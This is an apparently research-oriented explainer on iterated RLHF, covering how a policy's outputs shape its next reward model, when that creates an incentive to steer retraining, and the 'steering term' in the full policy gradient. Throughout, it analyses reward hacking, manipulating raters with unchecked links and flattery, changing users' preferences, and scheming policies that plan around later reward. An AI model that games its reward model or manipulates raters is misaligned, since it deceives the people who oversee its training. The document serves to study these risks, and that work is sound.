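# When a policy's own outputs retrain its reward model

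## How a policy comes to shape its next reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance but most people can tell which of two attempts is better, such as summarising an article or answering a complaint. Judgements take time and money, so developers collect a limited number, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions to grade the outputs produced during training. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for each prompt.

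Many developers repeat the cycle, collecting new judgements on the latest policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. The policy therefore supplies part of the data from which its next reward model learns. Training may come to favour outputs for their effect on that reward model, which would give the policy an incentive that extends beyond the current cycle and into public use. Alternatively, the policy and reward model may drift over successive cycles without training selecting for the result. Which of these happens depends on the details of the training setup.

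### From comparisons to scores

The data usually consists of comparisons, each with one prompt, two outputs and a label marking the better output. The label may come from a paid annotator, a user or another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

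A comparison is not yet a score. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_A$ is then

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_B)-r(x,y_A)\big)}$$

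Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Chess ratings work the same way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

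To fit the reward model, developers look for the parameters $\phi$ that make the labels they collected as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss over the set of comparisons $D$, where $y_w$ is the output that won and $y_l$ the one that lost:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A comparison has a loss of 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. The loss is averaged only over the comparisons in $D$. The reward model can also score outputs unlike any in $D$, but no label directly constrains those scores.

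Policy training comes next. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

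The second term is the KL penalty, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi_\theta$ concentrates on outputs that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would seldom give. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point. They thought it might be unnecessary. A penalty that small lets the policy move far from its starting point.

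### One round of refreshing

The notation roughly follows *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Let $\pi_0$ be a model already trained to imitate good demonstrations. Round $k$ goes as follows.

1. For each prompt $x$, sample two outputs from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$. This is the point at which the policy's outputs enter the next reward model.
2. Ask a rater which output is better. The labelled pairs form the new comparisons $D_k$.
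3. Decide what to do with the earlier batches $D_1,\dots,D_{k-1}$: keep them all, keep a sample, or drop them.
4. Fit the reward model $r_k$ to the resulting pool by minimising the loss above.
5. Train the policy $\pi_k$ to raise its score under $r_k$, less the KL penalty.
6. Return to step 1 with $\pi_k$ in place of $\pi_{k-1}$.

The dependence runs $\pi_{k-1} \to D_k \to r_k \to \pi_k$ and then repeats. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the reward model's training distribution as "dynamically generated by the current policy". In step 5, $r_k$ stays fixed and scores the outputs of $\pi_k$. The outputs that $\pi_k$ produces in step 1 of the following round are not scored then, but they become the data for $r_{k+1}$.

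Real pipelines differ from this outline in ways that tighten or loosen the loop. The time between refreshes varies widely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a version in which every round adds a single comparison to a growing set. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), updates alternate between the reward model and the policy, with a simulator making the choices. Outputs can also come from sources other than the policy. Bai and colleagues often used several snapshots of their models at once.

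The policy that the new reward model scores in step 5 can start from $\pi_{k-1}$, from the original $\pi_0$, or from a blend of their parameters. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy each time instead of continuing with the old one. The policy that $r_k$ trains is then related to the one that supplied the comparisons but doesn't have the same parameters, so the phrase "its next reward model" is imprecise.

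### Why developers refresh

In the first round, $r_1$ learns from comparisons between outputs of $\pi_0$. Policy training then makes outputs that $\pi_0$ rarely gave more likely, and $r_1$ must extrapolate to score them. For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, note that outputs grow much longer during RLHF, so a reward model fitted to comparisons between short answers ends up grading long ones. Where $r_1$ scores unfamiliar outputs too highly, policy training makes those outputs more likely, and the score can rise while the quality it should measure stalls or falls (overoptimisation). New comparisons label the outputs that the policy now produces.

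Bai and colleagues also collected comparisons of their policies' outputs because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few comparisons. A policy trained for high scores tends to produce outputs in that range. But good answers are harder to tell apart. Their final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from their earliest models, 70% from an intermediate stage, and 67% from the refreshed policies.

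They also tested whether the gain came from refreshing and not just from the extra data. They trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, a third of it from the refreshed policies. Raters clearly preferred the second. But another third of the mixture came from that intermediate stage, where a reward model had picked the best of several samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the refreshed policies.

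Lang and colleagues point out that refreshing adds complexity and that keeping data quality high over many rounds takes work. They instead retrain the reward model on policy outputs without asking anyone for new labels. In one version, they sample ten outputs per prompt and group those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, they mark an output from it as better than an output from outside it. The preferred output therefore comes from the answer the policy gives most often, so the policy supplies the labels as well as the outputs.

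### The practice from 2017 to the present

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior and picked the better one. The agent kept acting while people compared clips and the reward model was refit, so the reward model was updated almost continuously. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to work from 2012 and 2014 on much smaller problems. They scaled it up and claimed that collecting feedback during training stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

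Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the loop to language assistants. For about five weeks, they updated reward models and policies roughly weekly and put the new policies into a chat interface, where paid workers chose between two replies at each turn. This phase added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 on helpfulness from earlier stages. A year later, Meta also worked in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. It makes it a rule to gather new comparisons with the latest model before each round of tuning, because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" otherwise.

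*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, is closer to current practice. The team built fifteen versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Once a version is live, the team samples its conversations with users, has annotators compare alternative replies, adds the new batch to all the earlier ones, retrains the reward models and trains the next version. The table shows how quickly a reward model goes out of date. It gives the share of comparisons on which reward models of different dates agreed with the annotators, where guessing would score 50%.

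| Latest batch in the reward model's training data | Sept. 2024 batch | Oct. 2024 batch | Nov. 2024 batch | Dec. 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These comparisons used logged conversations. When annotators chatted with the model live, accuracy on later batches was even lower, between 50% and 55%. The changing policy explains only part of the drop. User traffic and some of the questions put to annotators also changed, and a reward model has an advantage on the batch it was trained on because its training data came from the same weeks and the same kinds of prompts. Still, a reward model only a month or two old was not much better than chance on new data.

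It is hard to establish how common refreshing is today. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass and that developers repeatedly revise the preference data and reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama series as systems that have used the iterated method, but the papers it cites for this date from 2022 to 2024. Nie and colleagues complain that developers of conversational models document little. Some pipelines don't refresh the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new labels, so the policy's outputs play no part in training its reward model.

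### Three channels of influence

Suppose $\pi_k$ now supplies the outputs for the next batch. The chance that a particular comparison turns up in $D_{k+1}$ is a product of four factors:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\cdot\;\pi_k(y'\mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\text{label}\mid x,y,y',h)$$

Here $h$ is whatever the rater has seen before. The policy appears explicitly in the two middle factors, and it can also affect the last one through what it shows the rater. In a long chat, the policy also partly determines $x$, since the prompt includes its earlier replies.

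A policy most obviously influences its next reward model by determining which outputs raters can compare. If a policy answers every request for a dinner recipe with a full recipe and never asks about allergies, raters can't prefer the question, so $r_{k+1}$ has no label on it. Bai and colleagues worried about this because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's outputs, and they used several snapshots at once partly as a remedy. On a question about how US presidential elections work, their reward model scored a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written both answers by hand, but the training comparisons contained only model outputs, which Bai and colleagues suggest may be why the reward model failed so badly.

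The policy also determines which traits occur together in its outputs. Suppose its warmer replies also contain more emojis, and raters choose them for their warmth. If the score is $a$ times warmth plus $b$ times emojis, and the difference in warmth within each pair always equals the difference in emojis, the comparisons determine only the sum $a+b$, so the data can't distinguish a reward model that rewards warmth from one that rewards emojis. Nie and colleagues guard against this by filtering out some comparisons based on the difference in length or emoji count between the two replies. However, a trait can also spread without being rewarded. When they removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attributed to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

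Finally, outputs can change the rater's judgement. A reply that cites a web page looks well researched, and few people click the link. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies whose links led nowhere. Judgement can also shift over time. The same team found smaller gaps between models than in an earlier study, and one explanation they offered was that the workers had grown used to better models and expected more. A wider range of outputs would help with the missing allergy question and the emojis, but it would do little about the dead links, because there the label itself is wrong. More comparisons from raters who never click would only make $r_{k+1}$ reward links more strongly.

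## What counts as an incentive that spans deployment

An incentive that spans deployment is an incentive to behave, during training or in public use, in ways that bring higher scores after the reward model is next retrained. A policy that wins raters' approval with unchecked links has changed its future reward model, but that doesn't show that it had an incentive to. If the comparisons come from a released version's conversations with users, as at Meta, any benefit from changing the reward model comes only in the next round of training.

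### Influence

A policy has influence over the next reward model if its outputs make a difference to it. A difference needs a point of comparison, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a policy that does nothing. They study AI systems that change what people want. In their model, a person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the person scores each of the system's actions, and those actions can change $\theta$. They call the course that $\theta$ takes if the system does nothing the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution over the sequence of states:

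$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\;\neq\;\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that does nothing and $H$ is the number of steps.

Applying this to a refreshed reward model means replacing the person's state $\theta$ with the reward model's parameters $\phi$. We also have to define doing nothing, because a policy that gives no outputs supplies no comparisons. One option is to assume that the original policy, $\pi_0$, keeps supplying them. Carroll and colleagues concede that such baselines are hard to pin down in practice. With $\pi_0$ as the baseline, almost any policy whose outputs differ from $\pi_0$'s has some influence, so finding influence reveals little about incentives.

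The two kinds of influence can also combine. If a policy changes what its users want, the next reward model learns the changed preference from their labels. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may fail to undo an unwanted change, because users may express the new preference again.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* to describe cases where an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its inputs have also shifted, but the shift isn't auto-induced because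 the predictor didn't cause the snow. Auto-induced shift isn't always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing collisions. A refresh loop can produce auto-induced shift whether or not there is an incentive for it.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

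Suppose a policy answers health questions. If it writes well every time, it averages 6 points in each round. It can also mix in some clumsy answers without citations, which lose to its cited answers when raters compare them. That costs it a point this round, because the current reward model scores the clumsy answers low. But the next reward model gives citations more credit, and once the policy drops the clumsy answers it averages 8. Over two rounds, the trick earns 13 points and honest effort earns 12. (The sum assumes that both reward models share a zero point.)

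If performance means the total over both rounds, the incentive to play the trick is present. If each update to the policy uses only the current round's scores, the clumsy answers lose a point and training removes them, so the incentive stays hidden. Even if training responded to the total, a policy too weak to find the trick wouldn't pursue the incentive. This makes experiments hard to interpret, because a policy that doesn't steer its reward model may only lack the ability. Krueger and colleagues therefore built test environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed to it.

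Hiding an incentive also does not remove it. A model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training. If the data leaked into training, the incentive would be revealed. Changing the training method can also reveal an incentive, even when the reward stays the same, as Krueger and colleagues found when they added a layer of selection on top of ordinary training.

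Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if and only if every policy that is optimal for it changes how the reward evolves, compared with doing nothing. This definition doesn't involve a learner. In their example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates this content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he rates more of it at 100. The system's objective is the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his beliefs at the time.

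| Steps counted | Always show conspiracy content | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

An incentive to convert Bob appears at a horizon of three steps, but a shorter horizon doesn't remove every such incentive. Clickbait raises the rating immediately but reduces trust later, so it can be optimal when only one step counts and stop being optimal when more do. Carroll and colleagues ask which policies are optimal, not which ones training would find, so their definition corresponds most closely to an incentive that is present.

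### The incentivized episode

In both examples the answer depends on how far ahead the reward counts. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this span the incentivized episode, the time after an action during which training directly pushes a model to care about consequences. Training doesn't penalize a model for ignoring anything later. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can depend on what happens after that date.

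Carlsmith separates this from the intuitive episode, a unit developers find natural, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. Calling a conversation an episode doesn't settle whether training would push a model to accept a lower score in one conversation for a higher score in another. In his example, an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives ends up with 10 points a day, and one that always takes ends up with 1, so it may seem that training must favour giving.

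But suppose each update only compares the actions available that day. Today's agent can get 11 points by taking or 10 by giving if yesterday's agent gave, and 1 or 0 if yesterday's agent took. Taking is a point better either way, so the updates favour taking. Krueger and colleagues found that simple learners trained in a similar game mostly took, although one standard algorithm sometimes learned to give. Carlsmith says he is unsure about the details. An algorithm that strengthens an action whenever the reward beats expectations might strengthen giving at first, because agents that give are more likely to follow an agent that gave.

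In a refresh loop, a round takes the place of a day. While $\pi_k$ trains, $r_k$ is fixed and $r_{k+1}$ doesn't exist yet, so no update in round $k$ can depend on scores from $r_{k+1}$. Updates in the next round use $r_{k+1}$ to compare new outputs, and they normally give no credit to the earlier outputs that shaped it. But if developers rescored the old outputs with $r_{k+1}$ and trained the policy on the new scores, an output that had shifted the reward model in its own favour would earn credit for doing so. *Scheming AIs* contains a related warning that developers who edit an episode's rewards afterwards may accidentally lengthen the episode.

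Releasing a model to the public doesn't necessarily end the incentivized episode. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers keep sampling a released model's conversations, scoring them and updating the model, which he calls online training. A learned goal can also extend beyond the incentivized episode. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting them over all time, if both goals earn the same reward in training.

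A rater may also reward business advice because she expects it to pay off in five years. Her label pushes the model towards long-term profit, but it reflects what she predicts now, not the actual profit. Carlsmith therefore doesn't count those five years as part of the incentivized episode.

### The argument in four premises

For training to teach a policy to steer its next reward model, four things have to be true.

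1. The policy's outputs affect the next comparisons.
2. Those comparisons affect the next reward model.
3. The next reward model affects reward earned later.
4. Some process that shapes the present policy responds to that later reward.

The incentive is revealed only if all four conditions hold. If any of the first three fails, steering brings no later reward. If only the fourth fails, steering would bring later reward, but training doesn't teach the policy to steer. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee that a policy will steer, since the later gain must exceed the reward lost in the current round and be large enough to affect training.

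Developers can check the first three premises by looking at their own pipeline. The first fails for a recipe like Rufus-Air, which collects no new labels. The second holds only weakly if the new comparisons are added to a much larger dataset. At Anthropic, comparisons from the weekly updates made up just under a fifth of the helpfulness data. The third fails if the developers use the refreshed reward model only to monitor a finished policy, or if they never train another policy.

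These three premises describe a causal path from outputs to comparisons to the next reward model to later reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses diagrams of such paths to define a control incentive. A decision-maker has a control incentive over a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable affects its utility. A chess player would benefit if the opponent resigned at once, but has no control incentive over the resignation if no move can bring it about. A path in the diagram shows that a control incentive is possible. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some other decision would change expected utility purely through its effect on the variable.

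The refresh loop has the path necessary for a control incentive, but that path alone does not establish that the policy has such an incentive over its next reward model. Carey and colleagues analyse decision-makers that already maximise the utility in the diagram, so entering later reward as the policy's utility assumes the fourth premise.

The dispute is over the fourth premise. Ordinary policy updates count against it. Gauthier and colleagues show that these updates leave out the steering term, the part of the full gradient that reflects the policy's effect on the next reward model. But "some process" covers more than those updates. Developers may train several versions through several refreshes and keep the one that scores best at the end, which selects on later reward even if no single update does. *Scheming AIs* calls such arrangements outer loops and suggests that they may push much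 more weakly than the updates themselves. A policy that had acquired a long-term goal could also plan around the later reward it expects. Someone who accepts the first three premises can therefore accept the fourth for one part of a pipeline but not for another.

### Hard cases

When a policy returns to its starting weights every round, roughly as Anthropic's did, the outputs of $\pi_k$ shape $r_{k+1}$, but a successor earns the later reward. If performance means total reward across all the successive policies, the incentive is present. Ordinary updates can't reveal it, because the weights that influenced $r_{k+1}$ have been replaced by the time the reward arrives.

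Krueger and colleagues proposed a safeguard based on the same principle, called context swapping. Several learners rotate through copies of an environment, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next one. A reset offers similar protection only if nothing else connects the rounds. If developers choose starting weights or training settings by how well earlier sequences of rounds turned out, selection still acts across the reset. A policy that already cared about its successors' rewards would also have a reason to steer the retraining despite the reset.

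A policy may also shift its reward model by accident. Suppose $r_k$ favours long answers, so $\pi_k$ learns to write them. Raters happen to like them too, so $r_{k+1}$ rewards length even more and the next policy writes even longer answers. This counts as an incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition if every optimal policy under $r_k$ writes long answers. Their definition deliberately includes side effects. For instance, an objective that rewards only randomness might lead to random actions that happen to change what people want. They prefer this broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

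The control incentive that Carey and colleagues define is narrower. If the policy's utility is its score under $r_k$, then $r_{k+1}$ has no effect on that utility, so the policy has no control incentive over it. This definition is more useful for separating an incentive from drift because it takes the later payoff into account. A practical test based on the same idea is to ask whether $\pi_k$ would still have learned to write long answers if the developers were going to discard the new comparisons and keep $r_k$ for the next round. If it would have, its effect on $r_{k+1}$ doesn't explain why it writes them.

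Influence can also improve a reward model. Suppose $r_k$ gives 8 points to a confident wrong answer that deserves 3, and 3 points to an honest "I don't know" that deserves 8. If the policy produces both and raters label them correctly, $r_{k+1}$ should move towards the right scores. A policy trained on later reward would have a reason to give the honest answer and avoid the wrong one, because the labels would raise the honest answer's score and lower the other's. Gauthier and colleagues describe such a policy as self-correcting, so an incentive that spans a refresh can be good. But such an incentive wouldn't normally give the policy a reason to show raters the wrong answer just so that they could correct the reward model, because doing so would lower the policy's later scores.

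Finally, a policy might change its users' views with good arguments. Suppose many users think antibiotics cure colds. The policy explains why they don't, the users agree, and their later comparisons favour answers that advise against antibiotics. The policy has influenced the next reward model by changing the raters' views. But if $r_k$ already rewards clear and accurate explanations, training would favour this one even if the users' new views never affected a later score. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving a system an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve them might avoid good arguments and evidence.

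None of these definitions identifies which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues propose calling a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. They acknowledge that this test is strict and that in some settings only inaction passes. The explanation about antibiotics could fail it if some users would initially rather not hear the explanation.

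### Related problems that work differently

A policy that exploits a reward model's errors gets the reward in the same round, even if the developers never refresh the reward model. Refreshing it can make the problem worse without any incentive that spans rounds. Gauthier and colleagues describe a cycle they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors. They attribute this to policy training that does not account for its effect on the next reward model. Collapse therefore depends on the first three premises but not the fourth.

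A policy with enough access to the machine might raise its score by changing the program that collects information about its behaviour, or by changing the stored score used for the next update. When a policy instead influences its next reward model through comparisons, data collection, scoring and storage all work as designed, and the reward model changes because the developers trained it on new labels. Stronger access controls would help against edits to the code or the score, but they would not prevent this influence.

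Outsiders can also poison the data, for example by submitting false labels. This changes the next reward model and may change the rewards later policies earn, but the policy's outputs did not affect those labels, so the first premise fails for them and any incentive is the attacker's. If the policy instead persuades users to label its answers favourably, its outputs have affected the labels, so the first premise holds even though the labels come from outside.

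## What the policy gradient leaves out

The fourth premise requires some process that shapes the present policy and responds to reward earned after the next refresh. The first candidate is the training step, which adjusts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient. Ordinary training meets the premise only if that gradient includes the policy's effect on its next reward model.

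### The ordinary gradient

Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the usual objective, the policy's average score less the KL penalty. With the reward model's parameters $\phi$ held fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes output $y$ more likely. Each sampled output moves the parameters along its own direction, in proportion to its score.

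Suppose the reward model gives a full dinner recipe 5 points and a question about allergies 2 points. The update makes the recipe more likely and the question less likely, regardless of how the two outputs later affect the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of training myopic and give REINFORCE and PPO, two standard algorithms for this step, as examples.

### The steering term

To find out what the gradient omits, Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower gives its best reply. The policy is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and its best reply $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the set of parameters that minimises its loss $L(\theta,\phi)$ on the outputs of $\pi_\theta$. The leader's objective is

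$$F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

The policy's parameters now affect the objective in two ways, directly and through the reward model. The chain rule gives one term for each:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient and the second is the steering term. To work out $d\phi^*/d\theta$, they use the fact that a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=0$. This holds for every $\theta$, so the left-hand side doesn't change as $\theta$ changes:

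$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$$

Solving for $d\phi^*/d\theta$ and substituting gives the full gradient, written here as a row:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary gradient}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L}_{\text{steering}}$$

Read from right to left, the three factors in the steering term follow the causal path from the policy's outputs to its later reward.

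- $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$ measures how a small change in the policy alters the pull of its outputs on the reward model's parameters. It is zero if the policy's outputs don't enter the training data, which is how the first premise fails.
- $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into movement. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters move.
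- $\partial J/\partial\phi$ measures how much the policy's average score changes when those parameters move. It is zero if the reward model doesn't grade the policy, so that the third premise fails.

The fourth premise is that training uses this product. This is false for ordinary training, which computes only $\partial J/\partial\theta$. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to steer can be present, but myopic training keeps it hidden.

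The steering term is easier to interpret with an influence function, a tool from statistics. It measures how far the fitted parameters would move if one output counted slightly more in the training data:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that one output. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)$ over the policy's outputs, which is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score fastest. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the steering term equals

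$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The inner product $\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$ is positive if giving $y$ more weight moves the reward model in the policy's favour, and negative if it moves the reward model the other way. The expression has the same form as the ordinary gradient, with the inner product in place of the score. The two can therefore be added into what the paper calls the implicit effective reward:

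$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$$

Training on the full gradient is thus equivalent to ordinary training in which each output's reward is its score plus a bonus or penalty for its effect on the reward model.

This version assumes that each output has its own numerical label. When the labels are comparisons instead, the update to the reward model depends on its overconfidence, the gap between the chance it gives $y$ of winning and the chance that raters actually prefer $y$. If the reward model gives $y$ a 90% chance and raters choose it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.3, and training on the comparison lowers $y$'s reward relative to its rival's. The effective reward then averages the bonus over possible rivals. Gauthier and colleagues draw the rival from a fixed reference policy. When both outputs come from the policy under training, as in many pipelines,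 the steering gradient has an additional term.

The objective $F$ also simplifies the timing by having the same parameters $\theta$ produce the training data and receive the score. In a real round, $r_k$ learns from the outputs of $\pi_{k-1}$ and then scores $\pi_k$. The approximation is reasonable if the policy changes little between refreshes and developers train each reward model close to convergence. But it excludes strategies like the one with the clumsy health answers, where a policy shows raters one mixture of answers and is later rewarded for another. The steering term therefore measures the value of influencing the reward model for a policy that keeps behaving the same way.

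### A worked example

Suppose a policy's replies contain an amount of detail $t>0$. Detail helps up to a point and then gets in the way, so let true utility be $4t-t^2$, which peaks at $t=2$. The reward model gives a score of $wt$, which is too simple to represent a peak. After every small change in the policy, the developers refit $w$ so that the score matches the label for the current output. Raters label correctly, so $wt=4t-t^2$, which gives $w=4-t$.

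The ordinary gradient treats $w$ as fixed, so the slope of $wt$ is $w$, or $4-t$, and training adds detail until $t=4$, where utility is 0. The steering term accounts for the refit. One more unit of detail lowers $w$ by 1, which lowers the score by $t$, so the steering term is $-t$. The full gradient is therefore $4-2t$, and training stops at $t=2$, where utility is 4.

| Detail $t$ | Refitted $w$ | True utility | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
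|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The general formula gives the same answer. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(wt-4t+t^2)^2$, the three factors are $\partial J/\partial\phi=t$, $H^{-1}=1/t^2$ and $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=t^2$. The formula negates their product, which gives $-t$.

In every row, the reward model scores the current output exactly right but scores nearby outputs wrongly. At $t=3$, it would give 3.1 to a reply with $t=3.1$, whose true utility is 2.79. The effective reward for that reply is 2.78, because including it in the training data would lower $w$. A reply with $t=2.9$ would score 2.9, but its true utility is 3.19 and its effective reward is 3.18. The more detailed reply therefore gets the higher score, even though its true utility and effective reward are lower.

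A better reward model would remove the problem without any foresight. If the score were $at+bt^2$ and the developers kept labels from two different values of $t$, the fit would give $a=4$ and $b=-1$. The ordinary gradient would then be $4-2t$, and the steering term would be zero because new outputs would no longer change the fit.

### When flattery changes the labels

Suppose the policy also flatters the rater by an amount $f$. Flattery adds $f$ to the label but nothing to true utility, and the reward model has no input for it, so the score is still $wt$. Refitting gives $wt=4t-t^2+f$, or $w=4-t+f/t$.

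With $w$ fixed, more flattery doesn't change the score, so the ordinary gradient on $f$ is 0. In the next round $w$ is higher, but it is higher for flattering and plain replies alike, so comparing their scores still doesn't favour flattery. The steering term, however, is $t$ times $1/t$, so the full gradient on $f$ is 1. Training on the full gradient would increase flattery unless something else held it back. If each unit of flattery also lowered true utility by half a point, the label would still rise by half a point, and the full gradient would still favour flattery.

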